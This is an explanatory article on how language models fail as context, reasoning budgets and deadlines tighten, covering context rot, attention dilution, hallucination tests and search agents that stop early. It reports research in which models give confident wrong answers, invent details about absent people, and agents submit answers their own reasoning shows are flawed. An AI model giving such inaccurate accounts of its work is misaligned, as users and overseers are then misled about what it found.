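# How language models fail when context, reasoning or time runs short, and the checks meant to catch it

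## The three limits a language model works under

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks that last for hours. A model works under three limits: how much text it can take into account at once, how much it may write while working towards an answer, and how long the person or program waiting for the result can wait. As a limit tightens, the model may lose track of its material, stop before the job is finished, or give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. Engineers have built checks against these failures, from training a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer to having a person read the output, but the checks also use time and tokens.

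### Text, one token at a time

Models read and write in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens, as Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains. A hundred tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. To write, the model takes the whole text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can use. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-token reply takes 500 rounds. The process ends when the model produces an end-of-reply marker or the software stops it.

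Every round uses expensive hardware, so companies charge by the token. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the model it describes, Anthropic's strongest on general sale for technical work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI calculates the bill by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by its rate and adding the results. For a question about a 20,000-token contract, the input costs 16 cents and a 500-token answer costs 2 cents. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, which count as output, the total rises from 18 cents to 38 cents.

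Output is also slow. A model can process many prompt tokens at once, but it has to write its own one at a time. In January 2025 the engineer Awni Hannun ran a small Chinese model on an Apple desktop chip with a prompt of 120,000 tokens. According to timings relayed by Willison, the model read the prompt in 350 seconds, or about 340 tokens a second, and wrote at 31 tokens a second. Commercial services run on faster hardware. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a writing speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. At that speed a 1,000-token answer takes 19 seconds, and the longest reply the model may give, 128,000 tokens, takes about 40 minutes.

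### The context window

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes in this total the standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images, tool descriptions and tool results. The output the model is writing also counts, including its reasoning. Providers offer a large discount on recently processed text kept in a cache, but this text takes up just as much of the window.

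Leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens, or some 700,000 words. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four current Claude models, with at most 128,000 tokens of output. GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. Google's Gemini 4 Neon also has a million, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). Models that people can download and run themselves may have smaller windows. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists up to 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 family. Windows this large are fairly recent. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro took in 30,720 tokens, and Claude reached a million in general use only in March 2026, according to Willison's running notes. Even when a text fits in the window, reliability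 falls as the window fills, an effect informally called context rot.

The company that trains a model sets its maximum limits, but the software around the model, called the harness, can set lower ones. The harness gives the model its context, runs its tools and enforces its limits. Willison hit a harness limit in early 2025 after giving about 63,000 tokens of code to a model built to handle a million. The reply seemed to describe only the last file. Ollama, the program running the model, had a default context window of 2,048 tokens, and the usage report showed that the model had received exactly that many.

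Harnesses matter most for agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading what comes back. Between requests the model itself keeps nothing, so the harness sends the whole history again each time. Anthropic's *Task budgets* works through a small case, in which a model checks a code repository for security holes:

1. The harness sends a request of about 20 tokens. The model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a command to run.
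2. The harness runs the command, which returns 2,800 tokens, and sends everything so far, about 7,800 tokens. The model writes another 4,000.
3. The second command returns 1,200 tokens, so the harness now sends about 13,000. The model writes a 6,000-token report.

The job produced 19,000 new tokens, and the harness sent slightly more than that in input alone. The gap grows quickly as the run gets longer. If each step adds *k* tokens, a run of *n* steps resends roughly *kn*²/2 tokens. A hundred steps of 5,000 tokens fill half of a million-token context window but resend close to 25 million tokens, which would cost about $200 at Fable 5.2's full input price and about $5 if they all came from the cache.

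If the input alone is too long for the context window, Anthropic's service rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the reply then reaches the limit, generation stops, possibly during the reasoning and before the model has written any answer. Harnesses try to keep the window from filling up by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long context with a summary.

### The reasoning budget

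Most current models write out their working before they answer. Companies call this thinking or reasoning, and it consists of ordinary tokens that cost as much and take as long to generate as any others. A reasoning budget caps the number of these tokens.

In 2025 an application's builder could set that cap as a number. Anthropic's documentation from that year describes a maximum number of thinking tokens, which the model often didn't reach, especially when it was set above 32,000. Builders now choose an effort level, and the model decides how much to write at that level. GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, has five levels, from "low" to "max", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Gemini 4 Carbon has three levels and defaults to the middle one, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen adds a fourth on top, according to Google Cloud. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus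 5.5 to medium, and builders can't switch thinking off on either model.

Changing a model's effort setting can greatly change how much work it does. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and the drawing from GPT-6.2 Astra cost 11.55 cents at high effort, 17.70 cents at the next level and 88.71 cents at the maximum. If nearly all of that cost was for output at $40 per million tokens, the model wrote about 2,900 tokens at high effort and 22,000 at the maximum.

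An effort level does not cap output by itself. The hard cap is the maximum output for a request, which the builder or harness sets. With Claude, this cap covers both reasoning and the answer, so a model that uses all its tokens on reasoning has none left for the answer. Anthropic also offers a task budget, which falls between an effort level and a hard cap and covers all the steps of an agent's job. The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens and can finish its work in time, but Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it to finish an action.

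### Deadlines

A deadline is a limit in real time, after which an answer is useless or a preset action replaces it. A user sets a deadline by giving up and closing the page. The builder of an automated phone line sets one by requiring a reply before the caller starts talking again. A physical process can also set one, as when a machine has to accept or reject a part before the conveyor belt moves on.

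A deadline limits how many tokens a model can write. If a model writes *r* tokens a second and starts writing after *w* seconds, a deadline of *D* seconds leaves room for at most *r*(*D* − *w*) tokens of reasoning and answer combined. At 52.8 tokens a second, a 30-second deadline with a 2-second wait leaves room for about 1,480 tokens. High effort settings do not fit within such a deadline. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon at its top setting takes about 57 seconds to deliver its first token.

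Neither the user nor the builder fully controls *r* and *w*. Many customers share the same hardware, and a request that arrives at a busy moment may wait longer or run more slowly. Providers limit how much of this capacity each customer can use. On OpenAI's lowest paid tier, the limit for GPT-6 Astra is 500,000 tokens a minute, less than half of one full context window. Providers also charge more for speed. Anthropic states that fast mode for Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as quick at twice the price. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's priority tier for Gemini 4 Carbon costs $36 per million output tokens, against the standard $20. Customers who can wait pay less. According to TrustList, OpenAI takes 30% off if it may take up to two hours to return the work, and 40% off if it may take up to eight.

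### Limits that are real, mistaken or only stated

The limits described so far are real ones. The context window fills up, the output cap cuts the reply short, or time runs out, and rewording the prompt won't recover the missing tokens. It helps to allow more room or time, make the task smaller, or plan for the case where no answer comes.

A model can also act on a limit that does not exist. It may wrap up a long job as though its window were almost full when most of it is free, a habit informally called context anxiety. Something in its context or training makes it write the way a text would go if space were short. Most models are given no count of their remaining tokens to correct this. According to Anthropic, only two Claude models, both from the 4.5 generation, received such a count automatically, and the company has since retired one of them from its own platforms. Other Claude models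 get a countdown only if a builder sets a task budget, and the builder can miscount. A harness that summarises old messages must tell the server how many tokens it has already spent, or the countdown returns to the full amount. If the harness also reports tokens that are still in the conversation, the server counts them twice and the countdown shows too few left. To stop wrapping up early, the model needs correct information or training that removes the habit, and a bigger window does not help.

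A prompt can also express urgency without imposing a real limit. "Be quick, the meeting starts in two minutes" does not change the context window, the output cap or the speed of the hardware. A model has no clock of its own and cannot tell whether two minutes have passed unless the harness supplies the time. The sentence can still change what the model writes, because every token in the context affects the next one, and the model may skip steps it had room for. The easiest remedy is to rewrite the prompt.

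In practice, enforced limits get mixed up with limits the model has been told about or wrongly believes in, since a harness with a real deadline will often mention it in the prompt as well. The service's records help to separate them. When a Claude reply hits a hard limit, the record lists the output cap or the context window as the reason for stopping. When a model quits early because of a mistaken belief, or hurries because someone told it to, its turn ends normally and the record looks the same as for a finished job.

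### Four ways a task can end

When a task has a right answer, the model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by declining or saying that it does not know. It can also return no answer at all, because the service rejected the request, a limit cut the reply off or the deadline passed first. Abstentions and missing answers may look equally unhelpful to a user, but an abstention shows that the model had a chance to answer and found no answer it could support, while a missing answer is no evidence of how hard the question was.

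Most tests of models report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. In an invented example, two models take the same test of 100 questions, and neither runs out of room or time.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Model B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 70% | 86% |

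Model A and Model B tie on accuracy. But if a wrong answer takes an hour to correct and an abstention takes five minutes to look up, Model A has caused 40 hours of work and Model B 12.5. When abstentions and mistakes both score zero, guessing is the better policy for getting a high score.

Coverage, in the table, is the share of questions that a model answers. It has to be read together with the last column, because a model could answer one easy question out of 100, abstain on the rest and be correct every time it answers.

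Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. One that claims 50% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated but not much use. But calibration makes confidence usable. For example, a harness can hold back every answer below 80%, and the builder can raise or lower that threshold depending on how serious a mistake would be. A higher threshold lets through fewer errors but also fewer answers.

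A fallback is the safe action that takes over when the model abstains or no usable answer arrives, such as rejecting a sample, repeating a measurement, or handing the task to a person or another model. It is part of the harness, so someone has to build it. For example, when the safety filters on Fable 5.2 flag a biology question, most of Anthropic's own applications automatically pass it to an older Claude model, but Anthropic tells customers who build their own software on Fable that they must set up this hand-over themselves.

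## Why accuracy falls as the input grows

Because of context rot, a model can answer a question correctly when given only the relevant page but get it wrong when given the whole of a long document. This is partly due to attention, the calculation that sets how much each token in the context contributes to the next token.

### A fixed total of attention

Before it writes a token, the model compares its current position with every token in the context and gives each a score for relevance. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses the weights to mix the information those tokens carry. The formula for this step is called softmax. If *s* is the score of the evidence (the tokens that hold the answer) and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores of all the other tokens, the evidence receives the share

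*a* = exp(*s*) / [exp(*s*) + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

where exp(*s*) is the number 2.718 raised to the power *s*. Each extra point of score therefore multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a token that scores nearly as high as the evidence takes a great deal of weight away from it.

If the evidence scores 12 and each unrelated token scores 0, their weights are proportional to exp(12), which is about 163,000, and exp(0), which is 1. A thousand unrelated tokens would therefore leave the evidence with 99% of the total weight. But a single statement that closely resembles the evidence and scores 11 would take as much weight as 60,000 unrelated tokens, because exp(11) is about 60,000.

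| Near-copies of the evidence | Evidence's share among 1,000 unrelated tokens | Evidence's share among 32,000 unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 84% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% |
| 5 | 35% | 33% |
| 20 | 12% | 12% |

As the input grows, the evidence a model needs gets a smaller share of its attention, which researchers call attention dilution. Unrelated text has this effect slowly. If there is ten times as much of it, the evidence needs a score only 2.3 points higher to keep its share. Text similar to the evidence is much harder to outscore, and adding more of it also tends to raise the top competing score, because the best of a thousand competitors will usually score higher than the best of ten. Several theorists have proved that dilution limits how sharply a model can pick out one item as the context grows, as Liu recounts in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026).

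The example treats each statement as one token and the model as one attention calculation. A real model runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and each head has its own scores. One head may still give the evidence substantial attention when another gives it little, and even a modest share of attention may be enough for a correct answer. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether dilution causes errors in practice.

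### What Chroma held fixed

In the usual test of long inputs, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the needle, hidden in a long stretch of unrelated text, the haystack. Leading models have scored close to perfect for years. The test is easy because the question and the needle usually share words, so the model can find the needle by matching them.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) ran a harder version of the test on 18 models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and every model did worse on longer inputs. The project began with a coding agent that, as one of the researchers recalls in a personal account also titled *Context Rot*, repeated the same mistakes and forgot important information as its run got longer. Because an agent's task also changes during a run, the team isolated the effect of length by keeping the question and the needle the same and increasing only the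 amount of surrounding text. They tested each combination at eight lengths and eleven needle positions, making nearly 195,000 model calls in all.

Accuracy fell faster when the needle resembled the question less. The team wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some that answered it indirectly, and measured the resemblance with software that compares meanings. The better models handled even the indirect needles well in short inputs, but failed on those first as the inputs grew. Since the models had succeeded with the same questions and needles in short inputs, those pairs can't have been too hard in themselves.

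The team then added distractors, sentences on the same topic that do not answer the question. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice the narrator had got from a college classmate. The answer in the needle was to write every week, and the distractors included advice from a professor and the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to abstain when they were unsure, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer.

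All 18 models did better at finding a stray fact in a jumble of sentences than in a well-argued essay. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they assumed the fact would stand out in the essay. Chroma has no explanation for the result, and the formula above doesn't obviously explain it either.

The test also did not reproduce a well-known finding from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, that models have more trouble with evidence in the middle of a long context than with evidence near the beginning or end. Chroma found no notable difference between its eleven needle positions. Position did matter in another of its tests, in which models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among the repeats. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came early. Some models went off task entirely, including Qwen3-8B,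 a small Chinese model, which stopped copying after several thousand words and wrote that it needed to chill out and perhaps go to the beach.

Chroma also ran a test closer to ordinary use, with 306 questions about a user's past conversations. Models answered each question twice, once from the full chat history of about 113,000 tokens and once from an extract of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. Every model did clearly better with the extract. Letting the models reason first improved both scores but did not close the gap. When asked how many days had passed between two events, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates.

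Chroma stands to benefit from this result because it works on retrieval, which selects passages so that a model need not read everything. But it published its code so that others could rerun the tests. A more serious objection is that, despite Chroma's claim, the tests may not have isolated the effect of length. A longer haystack contains more sentences, and some will happen to resemble the needle, so the number of similar sentences may have grown along with the number of tokens.

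### Length or competition

A model that fails on a long input may have missed the evidence, or found it and failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out the first possibility. They took short problems that models usually solve: school maths, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU test, small programming tasks, and adding up three numbers from a list of fifty. They put padding between the evidence and the question in each problem. In a separate run, they asked the model to repeat the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

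With essays added to the input as padding, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, could still repeat 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems had fallen by 24.2%. This suggests that the model could find a problem in the input and still fail to solve it.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama's accuracy still fell, by 7 points on school maths and by 48 on the sums. In one case with 25,000 spaces, a model calculated that *x*₂ equals 100, then wrote a few lines later that it did not have the value of *x*₂. Even when the evidence came just before the question, after all the spaces, Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B, a similar model, lost up to 17.

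In their last test, Du and colleagues masked the padding, so the model's attention skipped those tokens but the position numbering still counted them. The model attended to exactly the same text as in the short problem, but the question came up to 30,000 positions after the evidence. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the sums and from 62.8% to 41.7% on the exam questions. They concluded that length alone reduces accuracy, even without distraction and with perfect retrieval.

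The larger commercial models of the time were less affected by blank spaces. GPT-4o got every sum right at all lengths and lost 7 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 improved on school maths. But Claude dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so weaker reasoning can't explain Claude's result. Many of its replies probably contained no usable choice.

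Liu disputes the conclusion about length. The experiment in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* uses a very simple task. Somewhere in the context stands a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and at the end the model has to supply the code. Liu kept the length and the position of the sentence fixed and changed only what surrounded it. The padding was neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same text masked, or more statements of the form "The secret code of the … is …". The five models were small, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The results for one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were far apart:

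| What surrounds the evidence | Accuracy | Typical fall in the probability of the right code at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 96–99% at 32,000 tokens | less than 1% |
| The same text, masked | 48–54% at 32,000 tokens | to about a third |
| Statements in the same form | 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | to less than a hundredth |

Adding some 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce accuracy, but masking the same text so that the model could not see it cut accuracy roughly in half. This is a strong argument against using masking to measure the effect of length. A model that skips 30,000 positions has a gap in its input unlike any it saw in training, and that gap may cause the loss. Du and colleagues' figures hint at this. On programming tasks, Llama lost 19.4 points when the added text was blank spaces and 50 points when it was masked, even though masking removes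 any distraction the spaces might cause.

Liu also measured attention directly, by picking the eight heads in each model that gave the evidence the most weight in a short context and recording the share they gave it in every trial. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of that share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, depending on the model. Length accounted for 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right answer lost almost no probability until the share fell to about 0.35, and below that point the losses rose steeply. This fits the softmax account well and would explain why a model can seem unaffected as the input grows and then fail abruptly. But Liu did not manipulate attention, so the correlation doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

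Most of the competing statements concerned other things, such as the code of some other noun, and these barely reduced accuracy. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models kept 97% to 100% accuracy as long as no other statement gave a code for the river. Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. As Liu describes the task, nothing in the context marks 4821 as the true code and the other as false, so even a careful person could not tell which was correct.

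A good part of the loss arose because the question had no determinable answer when the context contained contradictory codes. A model that split its probability evenly would give the right code half its former probability with one rival code and a quarter with three. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse, typically giving it about a quarter with one rival and about a twelfth with three. Every context of 4,000 tokens or more contained at least one such contradiction, so the results at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens do not show what happens when the competitors merely look similar. Chroma's distractors, which lowered accuracy, are better evidence on that because its question had one correct answer.

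Finding a code is also much easier than doing maths. Liu ran a small check on MMLU questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 4,000 tokens of padding. The model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the neutral text masked and 36.0% with blank spaces. The harm from blank spaces weakens the second of Du and colleagues' controls as well as the third. Their first experiment still holds, because it padded the input with ordinary essays and accuracy fell on problems that the model could still recite. A Paul Graham essay on start-ups is unlikely to compete with a school maths problem. Liu did not test reasoning with visible neutral text beyond 4,000 tokens, and accepts that length itself may do harm there.

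Competition better explains why accuracy falls on lookup tasks, at least in small models. The cause remains open for reasoning tasks. The most helpful experiment would be to test larger models on the same problems, padded with tens of thousands of tokens of visible, unremarkable text.

What to cut from a model's input depends on why accuracy falls. If length were the only cause, cutting any 10,000 tokens would help equally. If competing information is the cause, the first things to remove are outdated versions, such as a superseded contract draft, an old price list or a test result from before a bug was fixed, even when they are short. Compaction shortens an agent's history, but it does little to reduce competition if the summary keeps two conflicting versions of the same fact.

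### Invented answers in document work

Companies mostly want a model to answer questions about their own documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how well 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this at different input lengths. Roig filled a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then used a program to turn it into documents from templates. Roig therefore knew the right answer to every question in advance, and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions needed one document, and others required counting or comparing across many. A third set was about people or details that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer had to be made up.

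Roig tested 26 of the models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of overall accuracy between the two lengths. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3, while one tiny model improved slightly from a very low score. Nineteen of the 26 models invented answers to a larger share of the trap questions at the longer length.

Eleven models also ran at 200,000 tokens, where some kept declining gently and others collapsed:

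| Model | Accuracy at 32K / 128K / 200K tokens | Invented answers to trap questions at 32K / 128K / 200K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% / 88% / 83% | 7% / 8% / 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% / 64% / 62% | 29% / 39% / 43% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86% / 83% / 57% | 18% / 10% / 47% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% / 86% / 38% | 7% / 14% / 72% |

GLM 4.7 lost the least accuracy of any model at 128,000 tokens, but its accuracy collapsed at 200,000. A buyer who had tested it only at 128,000 would have had no warning, so it makes sense to test a model at the input length it will be used for.

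Inputs of 128,000 tokens or more also caused some models to repeat themselves until they hit the output cap. This happened most when the software always picked the most likely next token, a setting many companies choose because they expect it to be the safest. For some models, that setting produced up to 48 times as many of these repetitive replies as one that allows more variety.

Roig's figures describe what a user would experience, but they can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Accuracy fell most on questions that ask for a total, which may cover more documents as the input grows. Between the shortest and longest inputs, Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93% to 61% on these questions, while it still answered 82% of the single-document questions correctly. The trap questions separate length from difficulty better, because the right answer is always that the documents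 do not contain the information. But more documents still mean more names that resemble the missing one, and a model that gives too much attention to a near match may report that person's details. Roig did not test this explanation, but it would fit Liu's and Chroma's results.

### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can repeat the evidence from a long input but still fails to use it, one remedy is to separate the two tasks. Du and colleagues first ask the model to copy out everything in the input relevant to the question. The harness then sends the model a new request containing only the copied passages and the question. A user can do the same by hand, by pasting the relevant passages and the question into a new chat.

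On school maths problems padded with essays to about 26,000 tokens, reciting the problem raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. A little of that gain comes from restating the problem rather than from shortening the input, since the method also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% with no padding. The rest of the gain is still large, and reciting brought the model most of the way back to its score on short problems.

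GPT-4o gained much less from reciting. Du and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions from RULER, an established test in which the model has to find the answer among many documents. On the harder set, the gain reached 4 points at 32,000 tokens, from 68.4% to 72.4%, and was 2.2 points at 128,000. On the easier set, GPT-4o scored 88.2% at 128,000 tokens with or without reciting.

Reciting works only if the model copies out the right passages. If it misses one, the second request can't recover it, and the model may answer wrongly or abstain on a question that the full document would have settled. Du and colleagues found that the smaller models missed enough passages on RULER that reciting lowered their scores. Reciting also takes longer, because the model has to write out the passages before answering.

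Having the model recite the relevant text and then answer from it in a fresh request removes both the extra length and the competing passages. Reciting can therefore help even when nobody knows which of the two lowered accuracy, but for the same reason it can't settle which one did.

### How far the problem has shrunk

The models in these experiments are small, or old by the standards of late 2026. The Chroma researcher stresses that the results describe models as of July 2025 and that more training might make models steadier. Models have since become steadier on one demanding retrieval test.

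In a test called MRCR, the model reads a very long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, and has to return the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The version that the big companies now use has eight such requests. MRCR tests competition because the replies resemble one another, but it is fairer than the test with contradictory codes because the order of the requests determines which reply is correct.

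In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.3% on MRCR at a million tokens, and early in 2026 Anthropic reported 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges.

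*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against directly comparing scores from different companies, because OpenAI ran its models at a very high reasoning setting and others may not have. The two OpenAI scores are safer to compare because they come from one table. Between those two models, the shortfall from a perfect score on the longest inputs shrank from 26 points to under 4.

Newer models have sometimes done worse on long inputs than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was worse than Opus 4.6 at finding several needles in a long context, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, although it was better at software engineering.

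Models do less well when they have to use the information they find as well as locate it. In the GraphWalks test, the input is a long list of connections between points, and the model has to follow them outward from a given point and report which points it reaches. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1, according to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Some of this drop may not be context rot, because, as Chroma points out, a longer list makes a bigger network, which is harder to search. On an easier GraphWalks task, where the model only has to list the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

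The leading models of late 2026 can pick out a passage from similar ones in an input of most of a million tokens, which hardly any model could do a year earlier. MRCR, the only long-context test in OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, doesn't test whether models still invent answers about things the documents leave out, or whether they reason over a full window as well as over a single page. Those results also give each model's best score at any effort level, so a customer who runs the same model at low effort to meet a deadline may see a lower score.

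## Stopping early in long tasks

An agent sometimes quits a task while most of its context window is still free. It may report that it can't find the answer, submit a guess it has already found flaws in, or leave a program half written. In some cases the context contains many failed attempts, and giving up is a natural continuation of that text. In others the cause is context anxiety, the model's mistaken belief that it is running out of tokens.

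### Giving up on a search

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded how search agents end their runs. They tested four large open-weight models from China on three sets of hard questions. The agent searches the live web for BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, and a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp-Plus. It can search, open a page or finish with an answer, and it has at most 100 turns. The models' context windows hold 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

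A separate model read each agent's answer and last piece of reasoning, then sorted the run into one of four terminal states. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 98.7% of 300 sampled runs.

- **Give up.** The agent states that it can't solve the problem. One question described a family's affairs, marriages and a killing, and asked for the third-born sibling. The agent decided that this was a social-media riddle which no website had solved. The answer was the singer Bobby Womack.
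- **Uncertain answer.** The agent gives a clear answer, but its reasoning admits that some conditions are unmet. Another question asked who in 2005 governed the state with the lowest population density in its country, and added that the state has a long border with a neighbouring one. The agent named the governor of Alaska, having just noted that Alaska borders no other US state. The right answer was a governor in India.
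- **Confident answer.** The agent believes that its answer meets every condition, whether or not it does.
- **No answer.** The run hits the context window or the turn limit first.

On BrowseComp, 45% to 58% of each model's runs ended in giving up or in an uncertain wrong answer:

| Model | Confident, right | Uncertain, right | Confident, wrong | Uncertain, wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
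| GLM-5.0 | 41.8% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 32.8% | 2.2% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.2% | 1.8% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.8% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |

None of these runs filled the context window or reached the turn limit. Qwen3.5 made 22 tool calls on average before it stopped, and GLM-4.7 made 28. When they fail, GLM-4.7 tends to abstain, while MiniMax-M2.5 nearly always gives a name, which is worse for a user who sees the answer but not the uncertainty behind it.

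The models could answer many of the questions they abandoned. Xia and colleagues ran every question five times and grouped them by how often the model succeeded. Even on questions that a model got right at least four times out of five, in the failed runs it often gave up or answered without being sure.

They also had a model label each step of a run as struggling if it showed repeated failure or no progress. Longer runs and runs with a larger share of struggling steps were each more likely to end in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer, even when the other factor was similar. This fits the idea that a record of dead ends makes the model more likely to end a run this way. But hard questions produce both more dead ends and more of these endings, so the comparison can't show that one causes the other.

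Telling the model to keep going has almost no effect. Xia and colleagues prompted two of the models to continue searching, up to twice per run, whenever a run ended in one of these two ways. On BrowseComp, the share of such endings fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. On the other two benchmarks, it changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Compaction, trimming and sub-agents

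Changing the context works much better than encouragement. Xia and colleagues compared seven methods, which fall into three families:

- **Compaction.** When a trigger fires, the model summarises the run so far, and the search continues from the summary. The trigger was either a set length (32,000 tokens for the two web benchmarks), ten turns, or signs of struggle in half of the last ten turns.
- **Trimming.** The harness deletes old tool results without summarising them. In one version it waits for the length trigger and then deletes every result but the last. In another it always keeps the latest three turns whole and deletes the results from earlier ones. A combined version does this and also writes a summary at the length trigger.
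- **Sub-agents.** The main agent hands part of the search to a sub-agent, which works in a context of its own. The sub-agent sends back only a summary, so its dead ends never enter the main context. The main agent decides when to delegate.

The middle columns of the table give Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp, and the last two give each model's average accuracy over all three benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls | Gave up, or uncertain and wrong | No answer | Qwen3.5 average | GLM-4.7 average |
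|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summary at set length | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Summary on signs of struggle | 45.8% | 53.4 | 4.6% | 37.0% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Delete all but the last result | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Keep the latest three turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
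| Latest three turns plus summary | 48.2% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Summaries triggered by length raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on BrowseComp from 35.0% to 46.6%. They also cut the combined share of runs that gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer by 51 points, to nearly zero. Correct answers accounted for only 11.6 of those points, runs with no answer for 38, and confident wrong answers for the rest. Most of the runs that would have given up seem to have kept searching until they ran out of turns.

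Xia and colleagues therefore describe these methods as test-time scaling, which means using extra computation to improve accuracy while the model is in use. The description is fair, since Qwen3.5 did better largely because it searched more than twice as much. A builder who pays for each search has to decide whether 12 more right answers in a hundred are worth the cost. Triggering summaries later costs less. With summaries at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, tool calls dropped to 42 and runs without an answer to 16%. Accuracy was 45.0%, and the difference between the two settings was well within the variation between repeated runs.

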